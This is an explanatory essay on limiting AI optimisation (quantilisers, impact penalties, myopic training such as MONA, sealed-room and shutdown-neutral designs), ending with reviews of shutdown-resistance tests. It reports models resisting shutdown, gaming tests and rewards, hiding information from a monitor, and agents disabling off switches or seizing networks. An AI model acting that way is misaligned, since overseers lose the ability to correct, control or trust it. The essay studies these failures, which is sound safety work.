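Suppose one of a million typical actions is ruinous, and an agent picks at random from the best 1%, or ten thousand actions. In the worst case, the ruinous action is in that group, and the agent has a one in ten thousand chance of picking it. Keeping only the best ten actions raises that worst-case chance to one in ten. The risk is lower if the ruinous action scores badly, but the reason for limiting an agent is that drastic plans may score very well.

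The limits also add up over repeated tasks. At *q* = 0.01, a thousand tasks could bring the total to 0.1, compared with 0.001 if the trusted programmers did them. If 30,000 agents each did ten tasks a day, the guarantee would allow up to 30 ruinous actions daily.

Even this sum assumes that each ruinous action does its harm alone. Suppose an agent makes 20 small edits, each of which a programmer would make in one of two equally common ways, and one particular combination opens a hole in the company's security. Programmers would produce that combination about once in a million times. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 keeps the better-scoring half of the options at each edit, which leaves it one way to make each edit. If those 20 choices form the dangerous combination, the agent opens the hole every time, although no single choice became more than twice as likely. A forum post, *explained simply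 quantilizers*, gives the same warning about an agent that trades shares day by day. The agent could instead rank whole sequences of edits and keep the best half, so that no combination would become more than twice as likely. But landing in the better half overall is much easier than picking the better option 20 times in a row, so the work would improve less.

The inequality that limits a quantiliser's chance of doing harm also limits its chance of finding a rare good idea. Suppose a task needs an idea that people would produce once in a billion tries. At *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser finds it at most once in ten million tries. To find it reliably, the agent needs a *q* of about one in a billion, but then the upper bound on the probability of the ruinous action is 1,000. Since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee gives no protection. The method therefore suits work that capable people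 already do fairly often, such as fixing ordinary bugs, and becomes less useful for work far beyond them. Designers could extend its range somewhat by trusting a better source, such as a team of experts with a year to spend, because good ideas would be less rare there.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. A model trained to predict programmers will assign some probability to things no programmer would do, and the quantiliser can multiply those mistakes as well. They also worry that lowering *q* improves performance and raises the risk together, possibly until the system fails suddenly, and that a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to keep lowering it. A quantiliser also has no special reason to build its successors as quantilisers.

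The guarantee can also be weak when the trusted actions carry large hidden gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose half of all programmers' repairs cause an unscored loss worth 10 and the other half an unscored gain worth 10. On average, the programmers do no harm. A quantiliser that keeps the better-scoring half of the repairs might keep only the ones that cause the loss. The average loss, not counting gains, would only double from 5 to 10, which is within the bound, but there would be no gains left to offset it. MIRI lists this among the cases where ordinary quantilisers do badly.

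### Why does pushing harder on a score break it?

Thresholds and quantilisers are both meant to cope with a score that only approximates what people want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example in which a language model gives one of three answers. The reward gives a weight of 0.6 to how acceptable the answer really is and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature.

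| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability, so a maximiser always gives it. The reward still looks informative in everyday use, because the third answer hardly ever comes up and the first scores higher than the second on both.

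A calculation added here applies quantilisers of different strengths to these numbers and shows the danger of selecting too strongly for reward. Plain imitation has an average acceptability of 0.74. Keeping the highest-reward half of the answers raises this to 0.88, since the agent now mostly gives the first answer. Keeping only the top tenth lowers it to 0.80, because the third answer now makes up a fifth of the output. At 4% the average is 0.65, worse than imitation, and at 2% only the bad answer is left. The reward rises at every step, so someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

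Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways a proxy, a score that stands in for the real aim, can fail. They say these failures tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger.

The first kind of failure is regressional. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the correlation is imperfect, so a coach who picks the tallest players will find them less good than their height suggested. Likewise, the repair with the best test results out of fifty probably owes some of its lead to luck. This is mostly a disappointment, and a statistician can correct for it by expecting the winner to do worse than its score suggests, at least if their assumptions about the world are sound.

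Causal failure occurs only when an agent intervenes. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. Passing tests is likewise correlated with working software, but an agent that edits the tests can make them pass without making the software work.

Extremal failure appears when the agent pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The third answer in the table is a small example. This failure is hard to anticipate because it may not show up under weak optimisation. It is the failure quantilisers address most directly, because they keep the agent close to typical actions. Demski and Garrabrant compare the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Picking at random is safe, but a strong enough search might always pick the rotten one.

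The last is adversarial failure, in which something intelligent manipulates the score. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without an outside enemy, because a rich enough set of plans will include some that carry out adversarial strategies. An agent searching for a program that passes every test might find one that detects when it is being tested. Behaving well until testing ends would help such a program pass, so this failure is the hardest to observe early.

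Their ordering is a rough generalisation, and agents can edit tests without superhuman ability. But it explains why success at one level is weak evidence about the next. A company could measure and correct the first two failures in bug-fixing agents for years and still learn very little about the last.

### Aiming for a range

An agent can also aim for a target instead of a maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the reward with several measurements and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an aspiration. In its example, a shopper should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Buying more fruit or spending less is no better.

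The algorithm first works out which totals the agent could still reach from each situation. It then picks an action, with some freedom in the choice, and adjusts the target for what remains. In an invented example, an agent should make ten paperclips on average over two rounds, and in each round it can run a machine that makes eight or leave it off. If it runs the machine in the first round, it needs two more on average, so it runs the machine again with a probability of one in four. It ends up with eight paperclips three times in four and 16 otherwise, which averages ten, whereas a maximiser would make 16 every time.

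Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any aspiration that is feasible at the start. The computation needed to prepare for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves and their outcomes, except for one step whose running time they tested but could not prove. The format also suits bounded tasks. For example, a developer could require a probability of at least 0.95 that the bug is gone and at most 0.001 that any customer records are lost.

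The guarantee's main weakness is that it covers only averages. The agent in the paperclip example never once makes ten paperclips. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the total from varying much, but this is not part of the guarantee. The proof also requires an accurate model of a finite world in which the agent can never return to an earlier situation. A company's network does not fit that description, although Dima and colleagues report that early experiments with learning from experience, using a single measurement, look promising.

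The agent could still cause harm that nobody measures, as a satisficer could. A commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that this gets less likely as the list of requirements grows, because the things people care about are entangled and it is hard to wreck one while satisfying hundreds of others. Dima and colleagues instead use the agent's leftover freedom to make it safer, with criteria they call heuristic. One steers the agent away from situations in which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether by choice or through a fault. Another keeps it close to a default way of behaving. They advise against simply maximising such a criterion, since that would bring back the problem they set out to avoid. Instead, they make safer actions more likely.

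They also suggest that picking at random among adequate actions is a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be unusually harmful. This depends on what the adequate actions are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision rules, including quantilisers with a base distribution that treats every option as equally likely, so that a drastic plan counts as no more unusual than any other. If most of the ways to solve a hard problem involve gaining control of something, a random choice among them will probably do so too. A quantiliser's safety therefore comes mainly from the people it imitates rather than from choosing at random.

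### Tests of limited optimisation

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilisers on three simple games where the agent's score differed from the real aim. In one, a car was meant to reach a finish line but scored for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but scored for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where a player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Human players supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per game.

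Agents trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three games, and the quantilisers did better than those agents. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theory didn't predict this pattern well, since the method worked best at hopping but only pinball met the conditions for a guarantee.

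Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already found a theoretical limit to quantilising in tasks with many steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), they consider an agent whose reward sensor reads too high in some situations. A maximiser may stay permanently in one of these situations, while a quantilising agent spreads its choices over many situations with high readings, and most of those readings may be genuine. But if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between situations, the guarantee on its performance becomes weak.

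Developers can easily approximate a quantiliser by having a language model write *N* answers and keeping the one that scores best, a method called best-of-*N*. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *N*, so its chance of being chosen is at most *N* times its original probability. This is the same bound as a quantiliser's with *q* = 1/*N*. The starting model serves as the trusted distribution, and *explained simply quantilizers* recommends using one that hasn't yet been through reinforcement learning.

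Most developers limit optimisation in another way, by training the model on a reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. They usually measure this change by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that errors in the reward do more damage as the penalty shrinks, and that combining several reward models reduces the damage. It also calculates the highest reward a model can reach for a given divergence. Best-of-*N*, which picks the highest-scoring of *N* answers, comes close to that limit, although the reward may still be a poor guide to what people want.

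An average penalty gives weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantiliser does. If the original model gives a bad answer once in a million times, a new model could give it 10% of the time and otherwise keep the old proportions, with a divergence of only about 1.1. Best-of-100 sampling can have a higher divergence, about 3.6, yet it gives the bad answer at most once in ten thousand times.

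Recent tests on language models provide more evidence about the problem than about these remedies. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused the AI safety gridworlds, small grid-based games that score agents on a safety measure they can't see. Training directly on the visible reward reliably raised it, but hidden safety didn't improve and sometimes got worse. The paper attributes this to capable models pursuing proxy objectives, not to particular training choices. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) built a partial satisficer. While a model writes its answers, the method maximises one main objective and requires the others, such as harmlessness, to pass a threshold. Since it still maximises the main objective, the broom's problem could remain there. The paper leaves open whether thresholds reduce over-optimisation.

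Limiting an agent's optimisation everywhere also reduces its performance. A quantiliser picks a random good option both when it decides whether to use a password it has found and when it chooses a sorting method, where the best option would do no harm. The loss is probably greatest on difficult work, where an agent held near typical human choices would give up most of the advantage of being more able. There is little evidence on such trade-offs even for other safety methods. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a group of safer designs, most of which had not been tested in frontier systems, and calls for more experiments to learn how much they reduce performance and whether they can be made competitive.

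Taylor's paper suggests reducing this drawback by limiting the agent's impact only within a chosen domain. A developer's agent could then search without restriction for a faster algorithm but choose like a cautious programmer whenever it dealt with passwords, deletions or other people's machines. Someone would have to define that domain in advance, and a very capable agent could do harm through an action nobody had thought to include.

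## Can an AI's side effects and planning horizon be limited?

An impact measure penalises an agent for how much its actions change the world beyond its task, whatever the change is. It is meant to spare designers from listing in advance what the agent could damage. Other designs limit how far ahead the agent's objective extends, so that it gains nothing from power it could only use later.

### Penalising lost options

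Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly, and there is a vase on the shortest route. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare this with making an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would protect the vase but also forbid breaking the eggs. A penalty for such actions can protect the vase and still allow the omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not.

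Their penalty, relative reachability, compares the agent's present situation with a baseline, such as the situation that would exist if it had done nothing. It averages the loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state *s* of its world:

penalty = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

*N* is the number of states. *R* is 1 for a state the agent is already in, 0 for one it can never reach, and between 0 and 1 for one that takes time to reach.

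A crate sits in the middle of an empty room, three squares by three, and an agent can push it but not pull it. The crate can end up on any of the nine squares. Once it is against a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall, which leaves three squares. In a corner, it is stuck. If we count only the crate's position and ignore time, the penalty is the share of squares the crate can no longer reach, which is 6/9 against a wall and 8/9 in a corner. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the original arrangement, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. Under that measure, an agent that had already pushed the crate against a wall would have no reason to keep it out of the corner.

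Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each one, the agent estimates *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*), the most reward it could collect for that goal if it took action *a* now and pursued the goal from then on. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing for one step:

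Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*)

where *R* is now the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(*s*) is the sum of the values *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing).

To apply this to the room, suppose there are nine auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the crate ends up on a particular square. Doing nothing keeps all nine within reach, so the scale is 9. Pushing the crate against the wall puts six of them out of reach. The agent earns 1 for its task but loses 0.1 for the extra time if it walks round the crate (these numbers are invented). With λ at 0.67, pushing scores 1 − 0.67 × 6/9, or about 0.55, and walking round scores 0.9, so the agent walks round. With λ at 0.1, pushing would score 0.93 and the agent would push. If the task were to put the crate against the wall, the agent would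 still do it with λ at 0.67, because 0.55 is better than the 0 it gets for doing nothing.

Whoever chose those nine goals knew that the crate mattered. Turner and colleagues found, surprisingly, that random goals also work, and that as few as five were enough in their crate game. Destructive actions tend to change an agent's ability to achieve almost any goal, including goals unrelated to the damage.

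### Tests on small boards

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of them and for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt in the fifth. Each gridworld also had a side effect that carried a 2-point penalty, which the agent never observed. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

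| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
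| Same, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

All agents with a penalty in this table planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the game. A simpler version of attainable utility, which learned without such a model, failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

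SafeLife, a benchmark that Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, checks whether an agent destroys blocks of cells in its path, according to *HarvestBench* (2026). *HarvestBench* tests language models in a game where they must spend fuel to avoid killing animals. The instructions never mention the harm, so the benchmark measures what a model will give up to prevent a side effect that nobody warned it about.

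### Compared with what?

An obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the world as it was when the agent started. In one of the games from Krakovna and colleagues, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. When the agent was given a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with this baseline, it took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A coding agent with this baseline might block its colleagues' changes to the software.

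The penalty can instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. This avoids the problem, but gives the agent a reason to undo its work. In another game, a vase will fall off a belt and break unless the agent removes it. For several versions of the agent, a surviving vase kept adding to the penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. These agents removed the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. They also scored 0, against 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. Similarly, an agent that earns its reward when a bug disappears might restore the bug afterwards.

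The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. But this works well only if doing nothing is reasonably safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so an AI driver would not be penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

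Weak agents already make these mistakes, but greater ability would make some of them more serious. An agent that can only move a sushi dish can't interfere with much, but a far more capable one with the same baseline might prevent changes across a whole company or country. The "do nothing" baseline also becomes less suitable as people rely on an AI for more, because stopping work would cause harm.

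### Gaining ability at a low penalty

Relative reachability penalises only lost options, so an agent can become more powerful without being penalised. Losses-only versions fail the off-switch test because staying on doesn't take any options away from the agent. Attainable utility also penalises gains but, as Krakovna and colleagues note, it discourages desirable changes more strongly too.

Even a penalty on gains can be small when the gain is large. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 at every step, and each later step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. Staying on for ever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. The value is 250 if it does so now and 249 if it waits one step, because it can still disable the switch then. Before scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch is the difference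 between these values, which is only 1.

Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing longer futures. In one, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing throughout and gets shut down. The two futures differ substantially, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

The fix works because the chance to disable the switch disappears. If an opportunity stays open, a very capable agent could still receive only a small penalty for taking it. An agent that could take over a company's network whenever it liked would already have a high value for each auxiliary goal even if it did nothing today, because it could take the network tomorrow. Taking it now would change those values very little. A weaker agent with a single brief chance to take the network would gain a lot of ability by doing so and would receive a large penalty. The measure would therefore restrain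 the more dangerous agent less. This follows from the formula, but the gridworlds are too small to show how much it would matter in practice.

The penalty may also fail to limit delegation, because it measures what the agent itself could achieve. A helper program that took control of the network without changing the agent's own options might barely increase the penalty.

Neither method guarantees safety at any level of capability. Turner and colleagues prove that their learning procedure settles on stable values, but not that the resulting behaviour is safe. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld. The evidence that the penalties work comes from weak agents in environments that were fully understood by the people who designed them.

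### Penalties for language-model agents

More recent work applies the idea to agents that use real software tools. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do one another favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes harming a team that isn't present. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty on harmful favours reduced the share that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. The penalty targeted a harm the researchers had already identified, which is an easier problem than discouraging side effects in general.

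Agents may also fail to apply their caution to new situations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models to ask for confirmation before using risky tools. Models that never saw descriptions of the tools' effects associated the habit with the tools' names, and lost much of it when given new tools. One remedy was to include the effects in the tool descriptions. This would help a coding agent recognise that an unfamiliar command deletes data, if someone had described the command correctly.

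*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest successor to attainable utility. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other AI models and tightens the penalty after each observed failure. Its guarantee covers the long-run rate of failures, and Overman and Bayati warn that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

### Making later power worthless

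Designers could make an agent give less weight to future rewards instead of measuring its effects. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 point per step from now on, or spend *k* steps collecting computers, earning nothing, and then earn 5 points per step. If its discount factor is γ per step, collecting computers first is worth 5 × γᵏ times as much as starting work at once. The agent gains by collecting them only if 5 × γᵏ is above 1.

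| γ | Collecting takes 10 steps | Collecting takes 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, the slow agent has no reason to gather resources, but an agent that can gather them in two steps does. A discount, like a deadline, therefore restrains faster agents less. The discount factor must be 0 for an agent to place no value on resources for later, however quickly it can get them.

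An agent with a discount factor of 0, which values only immediate reward, is called fully myopic. It would be hard to train such an agent to do work that needs preparation, such as writing careful tests before changing the code, because the benefit comes later. It might still take a harmful action if the reward were immediate.

### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way for a myopic agent to do work that needs planning. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the agent to maximise

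reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

With MONA, it maximises

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer estimates how useful the step will be later, and this estimate must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. If a later reward is high because the agent tampered with something, training with MONA doesn't reinforce the earlier steps that made the tampering possible.

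In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded first for writing correct tests, then for how many of them its code passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With the same rewards, the MONA model received less reward on its own tests but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training could improve it, and they think this affected what it learned.

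The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data were rigged so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass the nationality on through its tone. It described one applicant's finances favourably when she was Welsh and more doubtfully when she was English, with every other fact the same. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

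The monitor may have had little effect on the model's behavior, even though the model seems to have learned to evade it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The experiment supports the claim that a later reward can teach a model a hidden code more strongly than the claim that monitoring drove the model to use one.

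The third experiment was a gridworld in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original data and found that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and the MONA agent in none. The MONA agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

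That overseer had perfect foresight. Heath also tried approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a company would have. The best version never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilot runs, and Heath attributes the poor result mainly to too little learning. So it remains unclear how much performance would be lost by using a realistic overseer.

### What MONA costs, and where it stops

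An agent trained with MONA learns only plans whose steps look sensible to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move. They intend the method for systems much more capable than today's, where giving up some brilliant plans may be worth it to avoid harmful plans that nobody understands. They don't recommend it for current systems because they think people can still detect and correct most cheating.

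Basing approval on results can reduce this drawback, but it brought the cheating back in the loan experiment. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the copy's score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent optimised in this way has no incentive to influence its later states or rewards, and the proof doesn't assume the agent is weak. But the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step, and a more persuasive agent would be better at it. MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

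Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptably dangerous in it. For a human-level coding agent, editing one file might be a small enough step. Farquhar and colleagues say the safe step for a strongly superhuman AI could be very short, but they don't know how short. A single message from such a system might be too large a step if it could persuade an administrator to hand over control.

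MONA removes one pressure towards long-term scheming, but a model may have picked up long-term goals from other sources, such as the character its developers tried to give it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might still pursue multi-step plans.

### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical confinement. The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The AI works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward for the current one. The episode ends before the operator can open the door, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

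The AI's rewards for an episode are fixed before its words can affect anything outside the room. Taking over the company's network, or gaining any other power outside, would therefore come too late to earn it any reward. It might still have an incentive to influence the operator or the equipment in the room.

The AI has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could get this wrong. It may conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer contains. Both explanations fit everything it has seen as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. An AI that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later alter the memory.

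Cohen and colleagues try to rule out the second explanation by penalising explanations for the memory they use during an episode. An AI that believes its rewards depend on events outside the room has to keep track of those events as well as the room, which should take more memory. They prove that a strong enough penalty can bring the probability that the AI eventually settles on harmless explanations as close to 1 as desired. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions while it learns.

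The proof depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the true explanation of the world is among those the AI considers from the start. To ensure this, the AI has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, so nobody could run the algorithm as written. The second is that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous explanation needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer an intuitive argument for this and some evidence that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments. This is fairly indirect evidence about a superintelligence trying to explain its rewards.

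The proof doesn't depend on the AI being weak. Cohen and colleagues argue that the design would stay safe even if the AI became omniscient, because it would then know that gaining power in the outside world couldn't increase its reward. The risk is greater early on, because the theorem covers only the AI's eventual behavior.

The AI's ability matters more to whether the room can contain it. The design blocks every known way for information to get out, but a much more capable AI might find an unknown one, much as the evolved circuit picked up radio signals that its designer hadn't planned for. If an AI could affect the outside world during an episode and benefit before the episode ended, it would again have a reason to seek power outside the room.

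A sealed AI could also do harm without seeking power. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so its answer only has to look correct to the operator. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this an existential danger, because people can discover the mistake and try again. That seems right for a faulty proof, but less so for a drug design that looks excellent and causes harm years later. The sealed room also rules out much of the work companies want from agents. A coding agent that can't reach a live server can suggest a fix, but someone else has to apply it.

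### An agent indifferent to how long it runs

Thornley's proposal lets an agent plan ahead but removes its preference for running longer. The agent has preferences only between futures of the same length. If it runs for a day, it would rather fix 10 bugs than 5, and if it runs for a week, it would rather fix 50 than 20. But it has no preference between running for a day and running for a week, however many bugs it would fix in each. The aim is an agent that works well for as long as it runs and neither resists shutdown nor seeks it.

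Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this principle in gridworlds, as Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible game lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, the maximum. One that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects for whatever length it ends up with, averaged over lengths. The agents learned to score nearly the maximum on both.

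Thorstad objects that an agent can get the top score for usefulness under this definition while collecting far less than it could. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that always plays the long game collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent plays each half the time and averages 50.5. Both get the top score because each collects everything available in the time it has. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

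Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail. That person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent does its best for each possible length but ignores its own power to change the length. A person who wants useful work done would often prefer the agent to take the extra time.

Giving an agent no preference for working longer does little harm on a bounded task unless the task needs the extra time. An agent that can fix a bug in an hour has no need to continue until noon. But if the repair takes all morning and the agent is indifferent between continuing and stopping at ten, it may leave the bug unfixed.

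Greater ability doesn't directly undermine the proposal. An agent with no preference about how long it runs doesn't value the extra time it would get by disabling an off switch, however easily it could do so. The main doubt is whether training can make a very capable agent neutral in this way, and whether the neutrality would survive in situations unlike its training. Success in small coin games is weak evidence on either question. Even a perfectly neutral agent could want more computers, because they would help it do better within any given length of time. It might take over the company's network to get them and still not resist being switched off.

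## Do AI agents keep to their tasks in controlled tests, and does this change with capability?

Most agents that companies use today are ordinary language models trained without the special objectives just described. To test whether such an agent keeps to a small task, researchers put it in a simulated workplace, place an obstacle in its way and measure how often it oversteps. The rates range from 0% to over 90%, sometimes for the same model on nearly the same task, so the wording of the task matters a great deal.

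### Shutdown in the middle of a quiz

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a short list of maths problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad, who considers this the most comprehensive study of its kind, reports that the three most capable of the 13 models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

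The result seems bad for bounded tasks, since a few maths problems are about as small as a task gets. But it is roughly what the break-even calculation predicts for an agent facing shutdown halfway through a job, and nobody had told the models that shutting down mattered more than the maths.

When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance to shutdown fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work. The rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

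Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that unclear instructions explain most of this. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on several versions of a similar quiz, running each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the quiz | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No warning in advance | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and that it must comply | 84% |
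| Clear statement that complying comes before the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after Gemini has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% makes Gemini look worse than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early or save the work. They also gave the clear instructions to o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and neither resisted in 500 runs.

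The test version that is most informative about bounded tasks is the one where shutdown came after the models had given their answers. An agent that has finished its task has little reason to resist shutdown unless it wants to keep running for its own sake. All three models complied every time. No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might return in a larger sample or a different environment.

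Some of the resistance may also have been an attempt to solve the puzzle. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. After a warning, Gemini failed to comply in fewer runs, but it mentioned this possibility in 89% of those.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that a clear instruction overrides the worrying reasoning without removing it. The models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, and they obeyed because they gave the instruction more weight. Developers can't write an instruction against every useful but unwanted step an agent might discover. One of the researchers replied that the quiz shows only a narrow kind of reasoning, "shutdown would stop this particular job", and is not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. That seems right, but a coding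 agent that disables its off switch until its job is done is a problem even if it would shut down without resistance afterwards.

Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the quiz, that the quiz is only one task, and that the persistent resistance came largely from one model. He thinks most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but harder to accept for the original version, in which o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten.

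### Blackmail with no task to protect

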